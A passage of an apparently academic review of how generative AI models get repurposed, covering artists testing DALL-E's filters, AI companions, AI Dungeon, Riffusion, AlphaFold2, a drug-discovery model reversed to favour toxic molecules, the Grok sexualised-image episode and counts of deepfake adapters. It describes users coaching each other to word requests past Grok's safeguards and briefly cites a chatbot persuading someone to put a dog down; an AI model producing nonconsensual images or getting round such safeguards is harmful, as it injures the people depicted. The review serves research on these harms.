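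The interviews also suggest that abrupt new rules could drive makers to other sites. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) reports some evidence of this from an anonymous forum where people make sexual images of others without consent. Civitai removed models of real people in May 2025, and resource sharing on the forum rose briefly in July and August. The paper calls this possible displacement. The evidence probably doesn't support a stronger claim, because the two-month delay leaves room for other causes and anonymous posts can't show that the same people moved.

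### Artists who work against the defaults

Users of a hosted model can't retrain it on their own computers and have to work with what the provider offers. In *Un-Straightening Generative AI*, Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues (2025) studied how 13 queer artists in the United States, including poets, painters, sculptors and a crochet artist, used such models. For five weeks in 2024, the artists had unlimited access to GPT-4 and DALL-E 3 through a website that logged their requests. They also met online every week to show slides and discuss what they had found.

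The study draws on Akrich's idea that designers write a script for their users, and on the theorist Sara Ahmed's idea of "queer use". Queer use means using a thing in ways its designers did not intend, or using it without being the sort of person they had in mind. Ahmed's example is a postbox in which birds have nested. Queer use is close to deliberate repurposing, and it isn't limited to queer people.

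The artists soon ran into the models' defaults. One asked DALL-E for "a queer person" and got thin, rich-looking people in their early twenties, nearly all wearing rainbows. Another tried 24 times to get a picture of "intimacy" and never got a same-sex couple. GPT-4 softened an angry letter. DALL-E added butterflies to a picture of a tornado, which the artist took as an instruction to have hope.

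Most of the artists seemed more interested in testing or breaking the models than in making finished work with them. The artist who had asked for "intimacy" arranged the results over a photograph of two men kissing at a protest, and left gaps for the five attempts that DALL-E had refused. The safety filter's refusals thus became part of an artwork about the filter, a use that developers probably did not expect.

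Other attempts failed. One artist, who missed the strange and broken pictures of earlier image generators, had GPT-4 rewrite a prompt repeatedly to get something ugly, but DALL-E kept producing tidy compositions. A Native American artist wanted pottery in the style of Juan Quezada, whose designs are highly asymmetrical, but DALL-E filled the pots with repeating patterns, even when the prompt ruled them out.

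Like the man who wanted a picture of a hanbok, the pottery artist had found a gap in what a model could draw from his chosen culture. But he could only reword his request, while the other man could train an open-weight model on better pictures. The freedom to modify open-weight models lets people make harmful adapters, but it also lets them correct how a model depicts their culture without waiting for its developer.

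The artists did find the models useful for tasks the models already did well. A textile artist made sketches for clients, the crochet artist generated reference pictures, and several people got help with cover letters. One artist spent a week inventing a queer technology company, including a pitch deck. GPT-4 handled the business side well but suggested a quotation from J. K. Rowling, whom the researchers describe as notoriously anti-transgender.

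DALL-E rejected 401 of the artists' 2,092 image requests, or 19%. This rate doesn't generalize to queer artists as a whole, because one participant made 713 of the requests, 1,499 requests used a prompt that the artists submitted more than once, and many were deliberate attempts to find the filter's limits. There was also no comparison group, so the figures can't show whether the filter treated queer artists worse than others. The workshops give better evidence of what the refusals meant to the artists. Several felt that a filter against sexual content also blocked ordinary parts of their lives, although one of them said there were plenty of things he wouldn't want such a system to make.

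The models are now old, so these faults may be gone. The method is still worth copying, because an assessor who read only the logs would see a safeguard working. The assessor would need the artists to explain what they had lost because of it. Shelby, Rismani and Rostamzadeh, in *Generative AI in Creative Practice*, similarly used a workshop with 15 artists from 10 countries to learn how they thought image models caused harm and what might reduce it.

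### Companions nobody planned

The artists knew they were misusing the models, but some people start with an ordinary use and only later notice that it has become something else. In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) analysed the top posts in r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit group with more than 27,000 members who discuss relationships with AI. They read some of the posts closely and sorted them with automatic classifiers.

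The researchers found that members had generally not set out to find a partner, and that companionship tended to develop as they used an AI for practical purposes. The most viewed posts prominently featured discussion of ChatGPT and pictures of members with their AI partners. Some members had wedding rings. Members reported feeling less lonely and having support at any hour, but the researchers also found concerns that included emotional dependency and a loosening sense of reality.

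This is accidental repurposing of an unchanged model. Nobody trained an adapter or bypassed a filter, and each request may have looked ordinary. A provider that checks requests one by one could miss the change, because it happens over a long series of conversations and partly in how the user feels about them.

The posts are good evidence that this route exists, but weaker evidence that it is the usual one. Top posts are those that other members liked or viewed most, and an unexpected romance probably makes a better story than a planned one. People who tried an AI partner and got bored have little reason to post. However, *Technically Love* (2026) points out that people on Reddit can write under a pseudonym, which makes it easier to discuss things they might hide elsewhere.

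Membership of such a group also doesn't prove that someone has an AI companion. *Me and My Bot* (Fabes, 2026) used several language models to classify 5,504 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI companions. Only 45% concerned the writer's own relationship with a bot, even though the search terms favoured the language of relationships and attachment. Among the 970 posts that focused on a relationship, companionship and romance each made up about 46%, and sexual content 8%. Emotional language was absent from 85% of posts about bots in general, compared with 33% of posts about the writer's own bot. The 27,000 members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI therefore probably include many people who aren't in love with a chatbot.

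One harm members described comes from the provider's control over a hosted model. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that members described grief after updates, when a companion no longer seemed like the same person. A provider may have good safety reasons for changing a model, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the overly flattering version of GPT-4o. But for someone attached to the old version, the update is a risk object that threatens the relationship, which is the object at risk. An assessor who had planned only for the expected uses of an assistant would have had no reason to count this as a harm.

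A survey is a better source than a forum on how common AI companionship is. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third said they had an AI companion, and 68% had asked AI for advice. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those with an AI companion must also have had human friends.

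These numbers and the Reddit findings together don't show how many young people drifted into a relationship with a general assistant. Some companies sell apps specifically as companions, and a teenager who uses one is using it as the developer intended. "Companion" could also mean anything from a romantic partner to something to chat with casually. The young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but a survey taken at one time can't show whether the AI made them lonelier or whether lonely people were more likely to turn to it. To measure accidental repurposing, Gallup would have to ask which product people use and what they first opened it for, then survey the same people again a year later.

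## Documented cases and incident records

Forums and interviews show how groups behave over months, while a documented case covers a single episode, usually with dates, names and the developer's reaction. Such cases are good evidence that a kind of repurposing is possible, and sometimes of how long the developer took to notice it, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens.

### AI Dungeon, 2019 to 2021

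Latitude, a Utah start-up, launched AI Dungeon in December 2019 as a text adventure without a fixed plot. Players typed what their character did or said, and a language model continued the story. The first version ran on GPT-2, whose weights OpenAI had released, and in July 2020 Latitude added GPT-3, a stronger hosted model. According to WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), the game won 100,000 players in its first month, and OpenAI later used the game in marketing to show what its technology could do.

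Many players used AI Dungeon to write erotic stories, and some got it to produce sexual scenes involving children. OpenAI told WIRED that it discovered this in April 2021 with a new monitoring system. Latitude, the game's developer, gives a different account in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, saying that it noticed players publishing such stories early that year and was the one to start the conversation with OpenAI.

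Latitude had promised an open-ended game and continued to allow erotic stories about adults, so these weren't far from the intended use. Sexual stories about children were well outside it, and Latitude had already banned players for them. But in the game's early months, some players noticed that it wrote children into sexual scenes unprompted, and community members later found unsafe material in the data Latitude had used for fine-tuning. Latitude removed the material and trained a new model, then found that OpenAI's base model contained unsafe data too. By then, Latitude had banned some players for text they hadn't written.

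Players who wanted a tireless co-author gained the most. One estimated having written more than a million words with the game. It is harder to say whom the worst stories endangered, because they were fiction. The AI Incident Database lists Latitude as the harmed party in *Incident 402*. Players were also at risk, partly from the attempts to fix the problem.

Latitude rushed out a filter, and players complained that they couldn't mention an "8-year-old laptop" without getting a warning. To satisfy OpenAI, staff also read stories that players had thought were private. In May 2021, about 100 excerpts appeared on the message board 4chan. AI Dungeon traces the leak to a contractor who was labelling text for OpenAI's effort to detect sexual content involving children, and adds that Latitude hadn't known its players' stories were part of that work. In relational theory, the safety measures had become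 a risk object, and the players' privacy was the object at risk.

Latitude stopped reading players' stories in August 2021. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) describes a subsequent compromise in which Latitude's own models answered requests that set off OpenAI's filter, though this slowed play. Latitude's rules, not the filter, then determined what those stories could contain. Latitude later changed its main supplier. According to AI Dungeon, its more recent policy is to leave unpublished single-player stories alone and limit what the AI will write.

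OpenAI was well placed to catch this early because it hosted GPT-3 and could monitor the requests, but hosting shows a provider how people use a model only if the provider checks. OpenAI required most of its customers to use its filters but exempted Latitude, and about nine months passed between the move to GPT-3 and the discovery.

### Riffusion, 2022

In December 2022, Seth Forsgren and Hayk Martiros published a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion that makes music. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on spectrograms, which are pictures of sound, each paired with a text description. In a spectrogram, time runs from left to right, pitch runs from bottom to top, and brightness shows how loud each pitch is at each moment. A user could type "funk bassline with a jazzy saxophone solo", get a spectrogram, and have another program convert it into a few seconds of audio.

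This kind of spectrogram leaves out phase, the point each sound wave has reached in its cycle, so the program has to estimate it during the conversion to audio, which lowers the sound quality. Forsgren and Martiros (2022), in *Riffusion*, explain that they changed the image model only by fine-tuning it, so the usual tools for Stable Diffusion still worked. Changing the random starting point produced a variation on the same tune, and blending two prompts produced a transition between styles.

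Nobody writing the documentation for an image generator would think to mention music, but the model was still turning captions into pictures. The only difference was that the pictures now represented sound. Someone assessing Stable Diffusion before release would have checked its pictures for problems such as nudity and stereotypes. They would have had no reason to play one as audio, and a check designed for photographs can't recognise a copied melody.

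Riffusion benefited its two makers and anyone who wanted to play with generated music. Composers of background music might have seen a threat to their income, though short, rough clips were not yet much competition. Forsgren and Martiros call it a hobby project in *Riffusion v1 Model*, the page where people could download the weights. They later founded a company based on it, which raised $4 million in 2023. Stability AI had little reason to object, and released its own music generator, Stable Audio, the same year.

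### AlphaFold2, 2021

AlphaFold2 is a model that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. DeepMind trained it on single protein chains and published the code and weights in July 2021. Much of what proteins do depends on how they attach to each other, so biologists also wanted to predict the shapes of complexes, which are groups of joined proteins.

Within days, two scientists found that the released model could already predict how two proteins fit together, without any change to its weights. Yoshitaka Moriwaki, in Tokyo, joined the two protein sequences with a long stretch of flexible filler, so that the model treated them as one chain. Minkyung Baek, in Seattle, instead left a gap in the amino acid numbering. If the first protein ends at amino acid 100 and the second starts at 300, the model treats them as distant parts of the same chain. Both scientists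 posted their results on Twitter.

DeepMind predicted in its *Nature* paper that the ideas behind AlphaFold2 would extend to complexes of different proteins in some future system. It hadn't realised that the current system could already handle them. This use was close to the intended one, and a few specialists with a strong interest in such complexes discovered it almost at once.

Structural biologists gained a free tool, and the main danger was that someone would waste months in the laboratory on a wrong prediction. DeepMind responded in October 2021 with AlphaFold-Multimer, a version trained on complexes. In DeepMind's tests, it predicted the contact between two different proteins acceptably in 70% of cases, compared with about 43% for the filler trick. That is impressive for a task the original model was never trained to do, but it means that more than half of the trick's predictions were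 wrong.

Other unplanned uses of AlphaFold2 had mixed results. BindCraft, a method published in *Nature* in 2025, runs the model roughly in reverse, adjusting the sequence of a new protein until the model predicts that it will bind to a given target. In laboratory tests, between 10% and 100% of the designs worked, depending on the target. Biologists also tried using AlphaFold2 to predict whether a single mutation would damage a protein, but several groups found it bad at this. Nothing in a repurposed model's output shows when a problem is outside the range its developer tested, so users have to find out by experiment.

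### A drug-discovery model in reverse, 2022

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, had a generator that proposed molecules for new medicines. It rewarded molecules that looked useful against a disease and penalised those that looked toxic. The developers repurposed their own in-house model, although they had built it on software similar to what anyone could download.

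A Swiss government laboratory had invited the company to a conference on how new technologies could affect chemical and biological weapons. To prepare, the team reversed the generator's objective so that it favored toxic molecules. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) reports that the program proposed 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold in less than six hours. They included known chemical weapons and new molecules that the model predicted would be even more toxic.

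The new purpose was the opposite of the old one but technically very close to it, because a program must recognise toxic molecules to avoid them. The same is true of many safety features. A classifier that detects abusive pictures, for example, contains information about what makes a picture abusive.

The exercise harmed nobody and benefited people trying to prevent such weapons. It is weaker evidence of danger than readers might infer from the figure of 40,000. The team did not make or test any of the new molecules, so some may be less toxic than predicted or impossible to produce, and anyone who wanted to make one would still need materials, equipment and skill. Because experts ran the exercise on their own system, it is fair evidence that AI can make the design step fast and cheap for specialists, but it does not show what an amateur could do.

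Urbina and colleagues did not share the molecules. They suggested that developers of similar models offer them through a controlled service, and that companies have a hotline for reporting suspected misuse. They also admitted that, despite long experience with toxic molecules, they had never considered the possibility of such misuse before the invitation. A developer's own list of possible misuses may therefore be incomplete, which matters to assessors who rely on one.

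### Grok, from late 2025

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. Users can ask Grok's account on X to alter a photograph, and it posts the result publicly. From late December 2025, large numbers of users asked it to undress people. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, date the surge in interest to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In the nine days to 8 January, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

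A researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected roughly 500 posts containing requests to Grok. The Guardian reports that nearly three-quarters asked for nonconsensual images of real women or children with clothing removed or added. Users also coached each other on how to word their requests.

Three groups tried to measure the output. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns against online abuse, took a random sample. Conger and colleagues used two AI models to examine a much larger set and checked a selection by hand. AI Forensics published the third count in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

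| Who counted | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, posted 1–7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million out of 4.4 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000, posted 29 December–8 January | 65% were sexualised images of men, women or children, or 3 million out of 4.6 million |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | 53% contained people in minimal clothing, of whom 81% appeared to be women |

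The results differ partly because the groups counted different things. Conger and colleagues counted only women and meant their figure as a conservative minimum. The Center included everyone, and its definition of "sexualised" covered underwear and swimwear.

The Center's figure for children depends on a small number of pictures. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 101 of the 20,000 sampled images were sexualised and probably showed children. Each sampled image represents about 231 in the full set, which gives an estimate of roughly 23,300. Sampling error alone means the figure could be between roughly 19,000 and 28,000. The true uncertainty is larger, because the Center used AI to help sort the images and it is difficult to judge a person's age from a picture.

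These totals count images rather than victims, and one woman could appear in many images. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that the Center didn't look at users' prompts, so its figure combines altered photographs of real people with pictures of people who don't exist. But the totals cover only what Grok posted publicly on X, and people could make more in private with Grok's app and website.

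It is unclear how far this departed from the intended use. The feature was meant for editing photographs, and X declared that it had "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity. But Musk had helped start the trend, and xAI advertised a "spicy" mode elsewhere in its products. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, argues that the lack of safeguards was deliberate and that the company had removed them or never built them. If so, the incident had more to do with the developer not settling on an intended use than with users departing from one.

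The women and children in the pictures were the ones harmed. Some of the women were famous, but others were ordinary users who had posted a picture of themselves and found an undressed version posted below it. X seems to have gained, at least in traffic. Its head of product announced on 6 January that engagement had reached a record, but did not mention the images.

On 3 January, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted a post from Grok's account that admitted "lapses in safeguards". The account belongs to a chatbot, so it's unclear whether anyone at xAI had approved the wording. *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (Indonesia Tribune, 2026) reported that X's safety account warned that users who asked for illegal content would face consequences. X then limited image generation on its site to paying users, and in mid-January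 stopped Grok's account from producing pictures of real people in clothing such as bikinis. Conger and colleagues found that the account would still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

These measures reduced the number of sexualised images but didn't eliminate them. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that found explicit material still on xAI's platform. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported findings that Grok still made sexualised images even when the user stated that the person had not consented. Such requests should be among the easiest for a safeguard to refuse, because the user's purpose is clear.

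Regulators reacted quickly but were slow to reach decisions. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* names Indonesia and Malaysia as the first countries to block Grok. In Britain, Ofcom (2026), which regulates online safety, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. The case was still open when Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was last updated in mid-October, but it had reached the stage where Ofcom decides whether X broke the law. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom has no power to investigate the generation of illegal images by the separate Grok service, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*.

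The European Commission was also still investigating in the week in early December 2026 when an EU ban on "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual reports X had published on the risks of its service assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". The reports concentrated on keeping children away from unsuitable content, which is a different risk from adults making sexual pictures of children.

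### How researchers count incidents

Databases of AI incidents collect episodes like these so that researchers can look for patterns. Li and colleagues combined two of them, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, and selected the 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault. They omitted a third collection, the OECD's incident monitor, because it gathers its entries automatically and uses a broader definition of an incident.

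Two researchers recorded what kind of output the system produced in each incident, who was harmed, what the harm was, and which failures contributed to it. They trained on a random tenth of the incidents, coded the rest separately, and met to settle every disagreement. They could record up to two harms and any number of failures per incident. The table lists their four groups of failures by the stage at which things went wrong.

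| Stage | Incidents | Commonest failure |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 112 | Problematic collection or use of data (86) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | False statements presented as fact (56) |
| Release | 9 | Unanticipated use (6) |
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198) |

About 60% of the incidents involved a failure in how somebody used the system, and 40% involved malicious use. Most incidents harmed people who hadn't used the system. Harms to autonomy, such as impersonation, were the most common kind, and all but one affected somebody other than the user. Users were most often harmed by false statements.

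This evidence suggests that testing a released model for errors mainly protects its users, because other people are mostly at risk from users who get exactly the output they wanted. Whenever Li and colleagues could identify the tool used to make non-consensual sexual images, it was built on an open-weight model such as Stable Diffusion. The later Grok episode shows that hosted models can also be used to make such images.

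An earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found instead that most of the harm fell on the people using the system. Li and colleagues take this difference as a sign that generative AI does harm in a different way. They are probably right, because deepfakes have no close equivalent in older systems. But the earlier team used language models to classify its incidents, while Li's team read theirs, so some of the difference could come from the method.

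Two of Li's coding rules could also affect the result. When it was unclear from the reports whether anyone had been harmed, the coders assumed the worst plausible outcome. For example, when a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down, the coders treated the advice as wrong without knowing whether it was. If an incident involved more than two harms, they kept the two most severe, judging severity partly by the size of the group affected, which made them more likely to keep harm to a community than harm to a single user. This second rule is unlikely to have created the overall pattern, but it could have exaggerated it.

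### When is a use unanticipated?

Only six of the 499 incidents received the label "unanticipated use", but the label is too narrow to show how often repurposing causes harm. It applies when a developer fails to foresee a plausible use of the system, and Li and colleagues class it as a failure of release, not of use. A fake video of a politician goes under malicious use, even if the developer built the model for film-makers. Like this example, most harmful repurposing is something the developer didn't intend but could have predicted.

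The same group included the category in a survey of 960 Americans, reported in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 24 short scenarios about a fictional chatbot called Waso, two for each of 12 kinds of failure, and showed each participant one. Half the participants read only about how the chatbot was used and had to imagine what could go wrong, while the others also read about the failure and judged how likely it was.

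In one of the two scenarios for unanticipated use, a college instructor who suspects students of using AI uploads their essays to Waso and asks whether it wrote them. The other scenario is a fictionalized version of AI Dungeon, in which players of "WasoGame" use a forum to share strategies for getting the game to produce sexual stories about children.

The researchers asked eight experts to check the scenarios, with four reviewing each one. At least three of the four accepted the researchers' explanation for both the essays and the game. But before seeing it, at least three had put the essays under "contested use" (uncertainty about whether someone used AI), and at least three had put the game under failed safeguards and malicious use. One expert doubted that any use of a general-purpose chatbot could count as unanticipated, since its maker never specified what it was for.

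That objection is good and also applies to repurposing, which also depends on what the developer intended. Predicting protein complexes is plainly a new use for a model trained on single proteins, but for a chatbot sold as a helper with anything, there may be no right answer about whether a use is new. An assessor can avoid this problem by checking the developer's records to see whether anyone tested the use before release.

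Participants in the 2026 survey rarely mentioned unanticipated use. When asked what could go wrong, they talked mostly about poor or false answers. This may be partly because most scenarios asked them to imagine being the user, which makes it less natural to think of themselves as the source of the harm. The survey also had 48 combinations of scenario and format, so only about 80 people saw either of the scenarios for unanticipated use.

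One participant said approvingly that AI had cured their psychological problems and helped them choose nutritional supplements, and that they sometimes used chatbots as companions. People who are happy with an unplanned use have no reason to report it as a failure, even if it might alarm a doctor.

### Which cases become known

A database can only include an episode that somebody noticed, found interesting and wrote about. The AIAAIC repository defines an incident as a sudden event that becomes public and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. This definition excludes Riffusion and the protein complexes, which are famous anyway because they were surprising. Thousands of less surprising successes, such as a shop using an image model to plan its window display, do not appear in incident databases or the news.

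A little arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Let h be the share of all repurposing that does harm, and suppose that a harmful case is k times as likely to be recorded as a harmless one. The harmful share of the record is then:

kh / (kh + 1 − h)

If 1% of repurposing does harm, and harmful cases are 100 times as likely to be recorded as harmless ones, about half the recorded cases are harmful. If they are 1,000 times as likely, the figure is about 91%. These values are invented. Nobody knows the real ratio, so nobody can work out the true rate of harm from the record. Almost all recorded cases could be abuse even if nearly all repurposing were harmless.

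Selection also distorts the picture of harm. Li and colleagues suspect that the databases contain too many sensational events, such as deepfake impersonations, and too few problems that companies discover in testing and have no duty to disclose. People who secretly use AI at work or in their studies tend not to report it. Because both databases define an incident as a single event, they also miss harm that builds up slowly. For example, the grief and dependency that some people report with AI companions may never produce an event to submit.

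The number of incidents does not measure the amount of harm. The AI Incident Database lists AI Dungeon as one incident, based on a single news report. A database that treated the Grok episode as one event would give it the same weight, although it involved millions of images. Counting each victim separately would produce a very different total from the same facts.

Records can also preserve early mistakes. The title of the AI Incident Database's entry on AI Dungeon states that players "manipulated" the game, which is true of some of them, but leaves out Latitude's later admission that its training data was partly to blame and that it had punished innocent players. The AI-written summary in the OECD's monitor, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), overstates the evidence by describing all 3 million images as non-consensual, which the Center's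 sample could not establish. Vergnolle also turns an estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children into "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, although the Center's definition included swimwear and its estimate could be too high or too low.

Public visibility probably explains much of the attention to Grok. It posted its images as replies on X, where journalists could collect hundreds of thousands of them. If someone makes the same kind of image at home with an open-weight model and shows it only to a few friends, it won't appear in any estimate. Even on X, outsiders see only part of what happens. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that the trade in AI-generated sexual images there extends well beyond Grok, and that X blocked research on it by AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit.

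## Counts of modified image and video models

Researchers can count derivatives in public repositories, which list every file users upload, including those that nobody has complained about and that an incident database would therefore miss. They have done this most thoroughly for image models, focusing on adapters that imitate real people.

### Two releases in 2022

In April 2022, four months before Stable Diffusion came out, OpenAI released DALL-E 2, which could reliably make nearly photographic pictures from short requests. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares the two releases. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its own machines, filtered sexual pictures out of the training data, blocked explicit requests and celebrities' names, and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers still got it to make some explicit pictures, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence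 that anyone used it on a large scale to make sexual images of particular people.

Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion in August 2022 with a licence, a user agreement and a filter for sexual images. None of these did much to restrain someone running the model at home. The company had held a beta test but did not report testing for this kind of abuse. It had trained the model on loosely filtered pictures from the web, which included pornography and, as a researcher showed in December 2023, child sexual abuse material.

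Early misuse of image generators mostly involved celebrities. Then, in September 2022, researchers published a way to teach an image generator to depict a particular person or object from three to five pictures. Hobbyists added simple interfaces, ready-made settings and versions trained further on pornography. A few family or school photographs were then enough to target someone, so almost anyone with a picture online was at risk.

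The comparison with DALL-E 2 probably makes hosted models look a little better than they are, because outsiders can count files on a repository but can't see what a private service produces.

### Filtering the training pictures

Stability AI's later versions make a better comparison. The company filtered adult content out of the training images for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. It seems to have dropped this policy for the XL version of July 2023, although the technical report doesn't discuss it. For each version, Kamachee and colleagues counted the derivatives on Civitai tagged NSFW ("not safe for work", which usually means nudity or sex) and calculated the ratio of these to the other derivatives. The last two columns are derived from that count and ratio.

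| Version | NSFW derivatives | Ratio to other derivatives | All derivatives | NSFW share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | 37,075 | 0.49 | about 113,000 | 33% |
| 2.x | 186 | 0.20 | about 1,100 | 17% |
| XL | 19,015 | 0.69 | about 47,000 | 41% |

Version 2 has about 200 times fewer NSFW derivatives than version 1, but it also has about 100 times fewer derivatives overall. The NSFW share only halved, so the drop in NSFW derivatives comes mostly from people not using version 2 and is weak evidence that filtering worked.

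The filter may be partly responsible for that too. A Reddit user quoted in the paper called version 2 "pretty poor for celebrities, artists, and NSFW content", and another said people had abandoned it because it couldn't produce NSFW content. Kamachee and colleagues accept that changes in the model's design or in users' tastes could also have contributed. In any case, people who disliked version 2 could keep using version 1.

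### Video models

Kamachee and colleagues see the same pattern repeating with video models. They took ten families of open-weight video models that were popular on Hugging Face in October 2025 and counted search results for each on Reddit, Civitai and a site that archives Civitai's files. They then divided each family's share of the NSFW results by its share of the other results. A ratio above 1 means a family appears more often in NSFW results than its general popularity would suggest.

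Alibaba's Wan 2.x accounted for 62% of the NSFW model results on Civitai and the archive, but only 41% of the other results. On Reddit, the shares were 40% and 16%. The paper names three other families as disproportionately NSFW, but the evidence for them is mixed. The ratio of Stable Video Diffusion's share of NSFW results to its share of other results was 1.90 on Reddit and 0.89 on Civitai and the archive, while LTX-Video's ratios were 0.04 and 2.33. Wan was the only family with a ratio above 1 in every comparison. However, it accounted for 94% of the NSFW finished videos on Civitai and 91% of the others, so nearly everybody making videos there used it, whether or not the content was NSFW. Search results are also a rough measure, since a Reddit post complaining that a model can't generate nudity counts as a result for that model.

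The paper then reviews what the ten developers said about preventing sexual images of people who had not consented. Five licences prohibited such images. None of the developers described a staged release, training to make the weights harder to misuse, or tests of what the model could do after harmful fine-tuning. The researchers wrote to all ten and got one short reply.

They conclude that developers who publish capable video models without filtering the data or adding safeguards foreseeably contribute to harm. After what happened with images, it is hard to dispute that the harm is foreseeable, but how much each precaution helps is unclear. Alibaba reported filtering explicit material out of Wan's training data, though only in a single sentence with no details, and Wan still became the favourite. The developer of Mochi 1 reported no precautions, yet Mochi's ratio was only 0.05 on Reddit and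 the same on Civitai and the archive. People may choose a video model mainly because it works well, whatever its developer did about safety.

The harm itself is growing. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images, found about 265 times as many photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2025 as in 2024. An increase that large means it found very few in 2024.

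### Adapters of real people

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, began with the 34,439 models on Civitai that their uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", which had 14.9 million downloads in total. The first appeared in November 2022, the month Civitai opened. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, an open-weight image model with better picture quality, and users added almost 2,400 models that December alone.

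The models came from 2,804 accounts. Half of the accounts had uploaded only one model, while one had uploaded 975. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that banning the busiest uploaders could slow the supply. Tips don't seem to be much of a motive, since the models had earned Civitai currency worth about $1,500 in total, or roughly four cents each.

Of the hundred most downloaded models, 97 imitated women, one imitated a man and two covered mixed groups. Most of the women were actors or musicians, and 14 worked in pornography. The term "celebrity" was used loosely, since more than a thousand models had an Instagram tag and one person depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

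The models' purposes are harder to determine. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not generate any images, so they relied on what uploaders wrote. About 14.5% of the models were tagged "sexy", but well under 1% were tagged "nude" or "nsfw". At the time, Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people on its pages but not the models that could make them, so uploaders had a good reason to leave out tags like "nude". Others may have added "sexy" only to attract attention.

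The 14.9 million downloads, an average of about 430 per model, are good evidence of demand for the files but almost no evidence of how many abusive images exist. One person may download a file and never open it, while another uses it to make thousands of pictures.

### What share of derivatives imitate someone

For a second count, Hawkins and colleagues labelled 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux by hand, based on each variant's name and description. They left out rarely downloaded files and repackaged copies, and included only LoRAs from Civitai. The table shows how many variants imitated real people.

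| | Stable Diffusion | Flux |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) | 186 of 1,286 (14%) |
| Civitai | 799 of 7,119 (11%) | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) |
| Both sites | 810 of 10,991 (7%) | 1,271 of 4,358 (29%) |

The total is 2,081, though the paper gives 2,083 because of an addition error. About 96% imitated women, and none of the model pages the researchers examined mentioned the consent of the person imitated.

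The gap between Stable Diffusion and Flux appears on both sites, so Civitai's looser rules don't fully explain it. Flux's realism is the most likely explanation. The selection criteria may also have widened the gap, because a Civitai file needed 250 downloads to be included, and a new model of a famous actor will probably reach that number sooner than a new model of an obscure drawing style.

Most of the derivatives were neither deepfake models nor openly sexual. The researchers found 619 whose names indicated sexual content, and 257 of those also imitated real people. This leaves about 12,900 of the 15,349, or 84%, in neither group. Some of these must be mislabelled, since the researchers identified sexual models by name alone, but it would take more than 5,000 errors to bring the share down to half.

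Counting files can also mislead about what people use. Models of real people made up 35% of the Flux variants on Civitai but 21% of the downloads, so they were downloaded less than the average variant. On Hugging Face, openly sexual models were 3.4% of the Flux variants but received 12.6% of the monthly downloads.

### A second count of Civitai

Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, collected the records of 40.6 million images and 231,252 models on Civitai, up to January 2025. Of the models, 9,948 could generate images on their own. The other 221,304 were adapters, and 33,804 of these (15%) were flagged "person of interest", meaning they imitated a real person.

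This count is within 2% of the 34,439 that Hawkins and colleagues found, and both studies found that most targets were women and that the most common profession was acting. The agreement suggests that the counting is sound, but not that the labels catch everything. Both teams used labels from the same site over nearly the same period, so both would miss an adapter made to depict someone's neighbour if it was uploaded under a vague name.

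Wagner and Cetinic also tried to count the people the adapters imitated. They used three language models to guess whom each adapter imitated and kept the cases where the guesses largely matched. This left 8,243 individuals, which means many of them must have had several adapters made of them. The method works only for people with a public record, so it misses most private victims.

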